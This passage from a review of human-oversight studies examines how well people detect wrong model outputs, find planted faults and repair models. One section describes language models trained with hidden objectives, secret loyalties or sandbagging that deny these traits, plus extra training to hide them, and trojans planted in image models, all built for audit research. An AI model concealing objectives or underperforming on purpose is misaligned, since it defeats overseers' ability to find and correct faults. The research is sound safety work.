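People took longer to read decision trees but made fewer mistakes in a row with them, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what they had overlooked. The trees' low ranking would not have shown this advantage.

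The second study had 60 participants and compared strategies for choosing each person's format. One strategy used only the person's feedback about which formats they wanted to see again. The "balanced" strategy followed that feedback when the person seemed likely to take the right turn anyway, and otherwise favoured the formats with which they had made fewer mistakes. People gave more positive feedback during the drive under the preference-only strategy, but they accepted more bad suggestions (*p* = .02) and took longer routes. Each participant compared the balanced strategy with only one of four alternatives, so these results come from small groups. The balanced strategy also required knowing which turn was right, and an overseer who knew that would hardly need the explanation.

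The researchers' main measure is *F* alone, the share of bad suggestions that people accepted. Someone who ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score. Route length partly guards against this, because people who reject good advice take longer to arrive.

A more serious limit is that the experimenters invented the warning sign, a mention of the weather, and taught it to every participant. Real models' errors seldom come with such a reliable sign. Participants who did well had learned that the sign meant a bad suggestion, and they remembered to look for it. This is knowledge about the agent, which makes the study unusual among tests of this type.

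### Checking the rules before the robot moves

Sometimes a person has to approve a system before it has produced any outputs. Engineers can write a robot's instructions in formal logic, and many researchers have claimed that people can read and check such rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested them on people other than the authors.

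They then ran a test with 62 people, including some who worked with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, and a set of rules that the blue team's robots would follow. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins the game.
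- The rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- The rules are invalid, because a plan could obey them and still lose.

Each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the rule sets in the study were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to get about 50% right, more than the participants' average.

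Participants usually recognised valid rules but misjudged most rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. With the loan model, this would be like approving the whole rule because applicant A gets the right decision. Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of students and researchers who already knew a related logic.

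Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (it correlated with the score at .28), but the 13 people who knew the field well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred rules in English to formulas or decision trees, but no format led to clearly better accuracy, so the unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. Siu told MIT News that the rules amounted to no more than a paragraph of text, much less than in any real system.

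This test requires more knowledge of the system than the exam experiment does. Participants have to work out everything the rules permit and compare it with what should happen, so knowing how to win at capture the flag is not enough. Failure is therefore good evidence that people didn't understand what the rules would lead to. Success is weaker evidence, since a person could choose the third answer without having found a losing plan. Asking participants to draw a losing plan would show whether they had found one.

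### Planted bugs and natural bugs

It is an open question whether people catch planted errors and a model's natural ones equally well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI on models that write critiques of computer code, gives some evidence. Its tests used Python code written by ChatGPT and models from the GPT-4 family, so its comparison between people and models is now dated, but its account of the bugs is still useful.

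The researchers used two sets of faulty code. For the first, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The second set contained natural bugs, from answers that an earlier human rater had marked down for a clear problem.

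The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural bugs, and more severe on average. The natural bugs were easier to find partly because the researchers collected only bugs that somebody had already caught. This excluded natural errors that nobody had noticed, which are the ones an overseer most needs to find.

Raters do seem to miss some serious problems in AI answers. The researchers ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and a convincing critique might also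 have led some people to find fault.

Neither set therefore shows how often people would catch a model's errors at work. The natural set probably overstates how well reviewers do. The inserted set could overstate or understate it, because it reflects the mistakes that contractors thought of and the blind spots of one critic. Planted errors can also be easier to spot if they look out of place. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to recognise code that someone had tampered with, and small models had difficulty doing so.

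The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent around 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did, even though the contractors had chosen bugs that a model tended to miss. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

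A written review can raise any number of objections, so it has no simple *H* and *F*, but the same trade-off appears. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. People who worked with a critic wrote more complete reviews than people who worked alone, and invented fewer problems than the critic did by itself. At the same level of completeness, these teams made fewer false claims than the models alone, which suggests that they were better at telling real bugs from invented ones, not just more willing to object.

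### Subject knowledge and knowledge of the model

A Python expert can find a bug in ChatGPT's code without knowing anything about ChatGPT, just as the banker caught the loan model's errors without knowing its rule. The exam experiment gives a sense of how much subject knowledge matters. Among people who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the answer judged 80% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem, although both groups knew equally little about the model, DeepSeek-R1.

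People who couldn't solve the problem did somewhat better with a trace (59%) or a two-sided explanation (57%). But this gain may not reflect any understanding of the model. A trace contains a lot of mathematics, and a reader who spots an algebra mistake has learned something about the problem rather than the model. The two-sided explanations came from a different model, so they could only have helped people understand the problem. For people who said they knew the answer, none of the explanations improved on their 80%, and they scored only 62% with two-sided explanations. Participants sorted themselves into these groups, some of which were probably small, so the drop may be due to chance. It could also mean that reading a list of possible mistakes can lead people to abandon a correct judgment.

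To find out what knowledge of the model contributes, experimenters could take two groups with equal knowledge of the subject, let only one of them study the model, and have both judge the same outputs. Any difference in *d′* would come from what that group learned about the model. Experimenters could also give the people judging the outputs a simulation test, as researchers have done with models that price apartments. Or they could show people only the inputs and ask where the model will go wrong. The banker can't do this until she learns that the loan model ignores debt (finding a fault like that in the model itself is a different test).

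A banker who can already recognise a bad decision can use this knowledge to choose which decisions to review. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and 15 of the wrong ones are among the 100 applicants with the largest debts. Suppose also that she is as good as the two-sided group at telling wrong decisions from sound ones, which is only modestly good. If she reviews all 1,000 decisions, about 3% of her flags are real errors. If she reviews only the decisions on those 100 applicants, she flags about eight of the 15 errors and 27 sound decisions, so more than a fifth of her flags are real errors.

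## Finding planted faults in a model

A fault is whatever in the model keeps producing mistakes, as distinct from a single wrong output. The loan model wrongly approves B and wrongly refuses C because it ignores debt. The fault is still there when the model decides correctly, as it does for A and E, so a reviewer could see many good decisions from an unsound model.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used. Such a network could do well at the hospital that supplied its training images and fail at another. The scanner type is a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

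### Planting the fault and scoring the search

To test whether people can find a fault, experimenters build a model with a defect they know about. Adebayo and colleagues did this with networks that estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of every child who had not reached puberty, so a network could learn that the tag means "pre-puberty". In other versions, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

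The network might have ignored the tag, so the next step is to confirm that the fault affects its behaviour. The researchers took images that had no tag and that the model did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and measured how often the output switched:

spurious score = P[*m(x* with tag*)* = pre-puberty | *m(x)* ≠ pre-puberty]

If 90 out of 100 images switch, the score is .90. A model counted as faulty if it scored above .85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it scored below .10 for all of them. Without this check, a failed search for a fault would be uninformative, because the model might not have had one.

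The sound model serves as a control. Suppose a tester inspects ten faulty models and ten sound ones. She rejects eight of the faulty models and six of the sound ones, and names the right cue for two of the faulty ones. Her detection rate of 80% would overstate her performance if reported alone, because her false-alarm rate is 60% and her location rate is 20%. The detection and false-alarm rates can go into the same signal-detection formulas as judgments of single outputs. Location needs its own score because people can reject a faulty model for the wrong reason, and would then try to repair the wrong thing.

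*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a way to measure how well people locate faults in training data. Experimenters corrupt some of the training examples, for instance by giving them the wrong label, and count how many of the corrupted examples people find.

### What people go by when they judge a model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and checked whether feature attributions revealed them.

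| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Emphasis on the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped the labels of 10% of the training images | Nearly the same picture whether an image had the right or the wrong label |
| Reset weights | Replaced trained weights with fresh starting values, from the top layer down | No visible change, for one family of methods |
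| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave the model images of a kind it had not been trained on | Sometimes the same picture as from a model trained on such images |

A test on empty scenes confirmed the background bug. The classifier labelled 97% of them with the animal that had appeared there in training.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale and gave a reason. The median ratings with the three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels. Participants also rejected the models with reset weights or unfamiliar breeds. Their main reason for rejecting all three faulty models was that the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could tell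 without knowing anything about the model because they knew the right answers.

The background bug is a better test of the heatmaps, because a model that relies on the background can still be right whenever the background matches. The medians for this bug were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants recommended the model anyway. The paper concludes that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions". That seems a little strong for this bug, since two of the medians were well below those for the sound model and most participants said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected. But the study compared the three kinds of heatmap only with one another, so it can't show what the heatmaps added. The researchers also note that people may rely less on the predictions when they don't know the subject.

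Experts with better tools can also miss planted problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a model trained on it to predict who earned more than $50,000, and one of two widely used tools for visualising what a model has learned. The dataset contained four problems:

| Problem in the data | Found by |
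|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two features that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

That is 11 discoveries out of a possible 44, even though the researchers asked about each affected feature by name and counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as a discovery. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the visualisations at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Like the clerk, this person had learned something true about the model but did not see it as a fault.

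Participants did much better on two questions that depended more on general experience. Ten of the 11 saw a problem with using a model trained on 1994 data today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Nobody received clean data, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues planted a fault in the explanation instead. About half the participants saw the real visualisations. The others saw versions with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged versions were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the other group. Few people in either group said that anything looked suspicious. Only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low rating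 for deployment. People with more experience of machine learning tended to give lower ratings.

### When nobody names the cue

A practitioner who already suspects the hospital tag can check whether the heatmap highlights it in tagged images. To measure how well this works, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a model that did not.

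| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .65 / .56 | .51 / .42 | .71 / .76 |
| SmoothGrad | .66 / .53 | .49 / .48 | .76 / .73 |
| Integrated Gradients | .67 / .46 | .47 / .41 | .79 / .77 |
| Guided Backprop | .81 / .61 | .76 / .63 | .88 / .81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model didn't. With the Gradient method on dog breeds, the sound model's heatmap was closer to the ideal heatmap for a faulty model. Anyone who treated a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would reject many sound models. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it.

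The task is even harder if nobody suspects the tag, because the available images may not include one. The researchers compared heatmaps of untagged images from faulty and sound models, and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert a practitioner to the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But even if explanations from faulty and sound models differ measurably, a practitioner usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

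In the same 2022 paper, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged whether to deploy a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. They tested three kinds of explanation (SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions) and a control condition with predictions only. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected an output. The table gives median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

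| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. With a warning, only the TCAV group did, and the researchers consider TCAV effective for visible cues that people know about. But the warning lowered that group's median ratings of the faulty and sound models by one point each. It may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

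TCAV also can't detect a cue that nobody has thought of, because the user has to define the concept first. Some other methods generate images from the model, so they aren't limited to the cues in a dataset. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test for such methods by planting 12 *trojans* in image models. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and an output that the attacker chooses. They also tried 16 feature attribution methods, which often failed to identify the trojans even when given images that contained the trigger.

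### People who use the model instead of inspecting it

Doctors have to notice that a model is unsound while they are treating patients, since they don't usually audit it beforehand. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician was meant to diagnose two patients alone, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's predictions. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

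The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the team trained to predict a patient's age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It therefore rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, not the lungs. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows how that changed.

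| Model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the models were biased, heatmaps helped by about 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2. The heatmaps might have done nothing, or they might have offset more than half of the damage from the bias. Hospitals can't rely on them given this result, though it doesn't prove that the heatmaps are useless.

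This study measures diagnostic accuracy, not whether clinicians detect the fault. A clinician who distrusted the model and ignored it would lose no accuracy, even without knowing what was wrong with it. Another might realise that the model was responding to age and still misdiagnose the patient. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to know what the heatmap means and work out why a model would use bone before concluding that it is using age. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

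*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well people performed a task with a faulty model and how well they located its faults. In the experiment, 42 people predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that displays how each feature, such as temperature or time of day, contributes to its prediction. The researchers trained the model on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and created implausible patterns, such as higher predicted demand in strong wind.

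The researchers told participants that the model was imperfect. Participants then worked through 16 cases with feedback. The model predicted eight of these well and eight badly. During this phase, one group could question an assistant built on a language model, and the other could read a fixed set of questions and answers. Both groups then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. For the questions about errors, they chose the range of a feature in which they thought the model's error was large.

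Participants predicted better than the model, with an average error of 99.31 compared with 120.56. They correctly answered about 48% of the questions about how the model worked (guessing would give 20%), but only about 33% of those about where it went wrong (guessing would give 17%). They may have improved on its predictions by using common sense. Someone who knows that cyclists dislike strong wind can lower a high prediction on a windy day without realising that the model handles wind badly in general. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants relied on common sense or recognised the model's faults. Everyone saw the plots of feature contributions, so the study couldn't test whether the plots helped. Everyone also used the faulty model, so there is no false-alarm rate.

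The assistant made no clear difference. People who could question it found 34% of the faults, compared with 31% for the other group, and their predictions were slightly worse (an average error of 100.73, compared with 97.87). The paper suggests that a much larger sample would probably give a similar result. But 42 participants are too few to establish this, because a small difference between two small groups is compatible with a moderate real effect in either direction.

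### Searching language models for hidden objectives

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, applied the idea to a language model by training it to have a hidden objective and having teams of investigators search for it. This is closer to the warned condition of the dog-breed study than to ordinary use, because the investigators are already looking for a problem. Their task is still harder than confirming a suspected hospital tag, since an objective could be almost anything and may affect only some conversations. The most useful score in such an audit is location, meaning whether a team identifies the objective, because developers can do little with a report that only calls the model suspicious.

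*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a similar format, with human investigators auditing models that may deliberately perform below their ability. Human audits like these show in detail how skilled people search for faults, but they involve too few teams or models to estimate how often investigators would find a fault in a flawed model or report one in a sound model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides enough models to estimate such rates. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 language models, including secret loyalty to a country and excessive deference to users, and none of the models admits to its behaviour when asked directly. However, they tested the models with an automated investigator, so the results don't show whether people given the same tools would do as well.

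### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

One objection to all these experiments is that a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this for language models. The researchers examined 33 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a trait so that it can be studied. They ran each model and its original version on text unrelated to the trait and compared their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The differences revealed what the extra training had been about, and an automated investigator that could see them did significantly better than ones that could only question the model. Ordinary training on varied data should leave much weaker traces. An investigator could therefore pass a planted-fault test by detecting how the experimenters made the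 model, a skill that might be of little use for finding natural faults.

The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds a check for leftover traces. The altered model and the original solve the same mathematics problems, and a classifier tries to tell which model wrote each piece of reasoning. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier can't tell them apart. A second check measures how many of the words suggested by the activation differences are related to the planted behaviour. The paper states the assumption behind both checks, that a realistic faulty model would generally resemble the original.

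Planted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. In AuditBench, models that had learned a behaviour from demonstrations were harder to audit than models that had learned it from synthetic documents, and extra training to hide the behaviour made auditing harder still. A real loan model that ignores debt would not normally have been trained to deny it. The detection rate in such a test therefore depends on how the experimenters planted the fault as well as on the investigator's skill.

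Using only natural faults would create other problems. Experimenters can use only the natural faults that someone has already found, which leaves out the most elusive ones, as happened with the naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. Casper and colleagues note that interpretability tools have uncovered previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. Scoring is also difficult because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so an unexpected finding could be a false alarm or a discovery.

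If planted faults are generally easier to find than real ones, failures to find them are more informative than successes. The faulty X-ray models switched to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time when someone added a tag. A person who misses that will probably also miss a model that does it 20% of the time, but a person who notices it may still miss the weaker version. People could also miss an artificial fault because it would never occur to them. This is less of a concern with Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists. They based the planted problems on ones that six other data scientists had described from their daily work, and participants still found only a quarter of them.

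## Repairing the error

A person can reject an output, or even name a planted fault, without knowing how to fix it. In a repair test they have to make a change, and the experimenter can check whether it works. This makes repair the most direct test of correction-grade understanding, though few repair tests cover all of it. Experimenters often tell participants that an output is wrong, and sometimes why, so participants only have to fix it.

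### Three kinds of repair

The bank's staff can correct the wrong approval of applicant B in three ways. They can override the decision. They can change the model's input, for example by entering B's income as 22,000, the amount left after debt payments, so that the model refuses B. Or they can change the model's rule, so that later applicants like B get the right decision without anyone stepping in. Some systems also produce intermediate results, such as a list of symptoms or a plan, which a person can edit instead of the input.

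Two rates are enough to score an override or a change to the model. Let *m′(x)* be the final decision, whether it comes from the overseer or from the altered model:

repair rate *R* = P[*m′(x)* = *y(x)* | *m(x)* ≠ *y(x)*]

damage rate *D* = P[*m′(x)* ≠ *y(x)* | *m(x)* = *y(x)*]

If *e* is the share of decisions that were originally wrong, accuracy after the repair is *eR* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *D*). Raising the loan model's threshold to 50,000 fixes one of its two wrong decisions and makes one of its three right decisions wrong, so *R* is 1/2, *D* is 1/3, and accuracy stays at three out of five. The rule that subtracts debt payments gives an *R* of 1 and a *D* of 0.

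When errors are rare, spoiling even a small share of the correct decisions matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a change fixes half of them but spoils 1% of the 980 correct ones. The change removes ten errors and adds about ten.

When a person repairs the error by changing the model, experimenters should measure both rates on cases that the person did not see while making the change. Otherwise, the person could add a rule that refuses anyone who earns exactly 48,000, which would correct only B's result.

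Experimenters have to score edits to an input or an intermediate value differently, usually by the share of cases in which the model then gives the output the person intended. If the model reports a probability, they can also measure how far the probability of the original output falls, which gives credit for near misses. Neither measure depends on whether the intended output was correct.

### Editing hotel reviews

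Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave the same participants a simulation test and an editing test. The models in the study classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can do this correctly only about 60% of the time, so participants could not do well by judging the reviews themselves. One model was linear, adding up a weight for each word, and was right 87.8% of the time. The other used BERT, a neural language model that predates today's chatbots, and was right 89.8% of the time.

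The 173 online participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in that output and, if possible, switched to the other one. They could change wording, such as "My husband and I" to "We", but not what the review said about the stay. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered. The test reviews still showed the live confidence figure but had no highlights.

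For BERT, the researchers compared local explanations, which describe a single output, with global ones, which describe the model's overall behavior. The local methods were LIME and Integrated Gradients. To get a global explanation, they trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews and used its word weights for the highlights. One group also saw the linear model's 20 strongest words for each class.

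| Model | Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Training reviews flipped | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
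| BERT | Imitator's word weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Imitator's word weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

The two tests gave different results, and the simulation test alone would have made the word list look useless. None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses, which were only a little better than chance in every group. But people who had seen the word list flipped more test reviews than people who had seen no explanation (by 18.7 points in the regression, with a 95% interval from 10.8 to 26.6).

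Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations between words and outputs without grasping how the model combines them. Those associations are enough to push the output in one direction, but not to predict the output for a whole review. About 18% of the words or phrases that people with the word list inserted into test reviews contained a word from it, which fits this account. The list may also have helped because it gave people words to add, whereas highlights can only mark words already in the review and so mostly help people decide what to delete.

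The other results are weaker. With the imitator's weights but no list, the gain on test reviews was inconclusive. Neither local method helped after the highlights were removed. LIME's readers followed its highlights closely, making 67% of their first word substitutions on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, but those edits lowered the model's confidence less than edits to words that the other methods highlighted. For the linear model, the paper's text describes the larger fall in confidence on test reviews as significant at *p* < .05, but its regression table marks it only as *p* < .1, and the interval (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero.

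Participants had to flip the model's output whether it was right or wrong, so the task did not require them to correct errors. Since both models were right nearly 90% of the time, most successful edits probably turned a right output into a wrong one. The test measures control over a model, but repair also requires knowing how the output should change.

### Adjusting a classifier's reasons

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) had people change the model itself. Explanatory debugging shows a user the reasons for a system's outputs and has the user correct those reasons. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning.

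The researchers built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. For each folder, its classifier multiplies together measures of how typical each word in a message is of that topic, and it also uses the number of messages already in the folder. The user sees both factors for any message. A bar chart shows the words the classifier relies on, and the user can add or remove words or drag a bar to change how much a word counts.

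The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only tell the classifier which folder a message belonged in. Everyone started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Accuracy here is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the classifier puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or leaves out ones that do.

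Afterwards, participants took a test about a new classifier for swimming and tennis messages. They predicted how it would sort 12 short messages and explained why. The researchers graded only the explanations, because participants could have guessed the right answers.

| Measure | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons: obvious words (out of 8) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Reasons: words with no evident link to the topic (out of 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
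| Reasons: folder size (out of 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1, classifier as used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1, all words as features, labels only | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The EluciDebug users did better than the other group at both understanding and repairing the classifier they had worked with, and each of their actions improved F1 about twice as much. But during the understanding test, only they could see a bar chart of the new classifier's important words. They could look up the less obvious words, so some of their lead may reflect the chart rather than anything they had learned. Most people in both groups got nothing right about folder size, although EluciDebug displayed it.

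Kulesza and colleagues also report that understanding scores correlated with F1 at .28, a modest link calculated across both groups together. EluciDebug users scored higher on both measures, so a correlation could appear even if, within each group, the people who understood more were no better at making repairs.

The result reverses in the last row of the table, where the researchers rebuilt everyone's classifier from the labelled messages alone, using every word in them instead of a short list. This left out all the changes that EluciDebug users had made to individual words. The labelling group did better this time because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. Their classifiers were the best in the study, even though they understood less about how the classifier worked. They only needed to tell hockey from baseball, because the learning algorithm adjusted the weights.

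### Correcting intermediate concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates whether certain human-defined concepts are present, such as a scaly patch on the skin, and then computes its output from those estimates alone. If a person corrects a concept, the output updates. The designers of these models had shown that accuracy rises when a program replaces wrong concepts with the true ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy also rises when people make the corrections.

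Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or a benign growth, with help from a model that was right about seven of them. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Some had an accurate model, which suggested the best move 99% of the time. Others had a model that the researchers had trained on aces and sevens of a different design, so it sometimes misread the normal ones. It suggested the best move 81% of the time.

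Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders that changed the concepts, as did 23 of the 52 players who had them. The concepts became more accurate in most conditions, but the model's diagnoses and suggested moves mostly did not, and sometimes got worse. Fourteen of the experts' 93 changes altered the diagnosis, and 29 of the players' 243 changes altered the suggested move. People who used the sliders did not make significantly more accurate final decisions. Just seeing the concepts did help the blackjack players (*p* = .042).

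The exception was the faulty blackjack model, whose suggestions were at least as accurate after people changed its concepts. Its weakness was in the first stage, where it misread cards that people can easily read. If the second stage gives the concepts the wrong weights, correcting the concepts won't help. Furby and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch, where the model relies on different concepts from the ones people think matter.

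The scores may also understate what people could do. The researchers classified only 48 of the experts' changes and 83 of the players' as attempts to correct an error. The rest included moving a slider to see what would happen, which is a sensible way to learn about a model but can lower its measured accuracy. The expert study was very small, and people chose whether to use the sliders, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't.

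Players who changed concepts also agreed with the model more often, on 87% of moves compared with 77%. Furby and colleagues warn that this agreement may reflect misplaced trust. Someone who adjusts a model until it recommends the move they already favoured has no new reason to make that move.

### Repairing language models and agents

Few experiments have had people repair language models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) studies changes to a model's reasoning steps, but language models write the changes. People did the repairs in two experiments from 2025, one with 20 participants and the other with eight in its main part.

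In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write and improve a prompt that told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, how to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Participants looked at the ratings their prompt produced and revised it at least four times. They then rated 50 new tweets themselves, and the researchers measured how often each version of the prompt reproduced those ratings. Because each participant's own ratings counted as the right answers, nobody lacked subject knowledge.

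Average accuracy rose only from 54.2% with the first prompt to 55.3% after four revisions. Nine people improved their prompt, ten made it worse and one finished with the same accuracy. Reviewing more tweets per round may have helped, since six of the ten people who received 50 at a time finished with a better prompt, compared with three of the ten who received 10. GPT-4o's explanations did not seem to help. Two of the eight people who used them improved, compared with seven of the 12 who didn't, though these groups are tiny and two people had left the explanation group by turning the explanations off. People's standards may have shifted during the session, and He and colleagues didn't have anyone rate the same tweets twice, so it is unclear how high a perfect prompt could have scored.

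In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the intermediate values were messages. A team of five AI agents had failed at a task such as finding how many at bats a certain 1977 Yankees player had. Participants could use a tool called AGDebugger to rewind the agents to an earlier message, edit it and resume the run. Six people first read failed runs and described the errors. Eight others received a summary of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer.

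Two of the eight participants succeeded, though the group gave the rewind feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. One of the two told the agents to sort a table before reading from it, and the other told them to write code instead of searching the web. Some of the others asked the web-browsing agent to visit three sites in one go, a reasonable request, but the agent could carry out only one step per instruction. These participants knew the task and had a list of what had gone wrong, but they didn't know enough about the system. Participants could also have changed the agents' standing instructions, which might have fixed later runs too, but nobody did, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something.

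### Success without understanding

Even the two successes may have been partly luck, because the agents can behave differently each time they run. The AGDebugger paper points out that a person who gets a better result after an edit can't tell whether the edit caused it. Repeating the run several times, with and without the edit, would help settle this.

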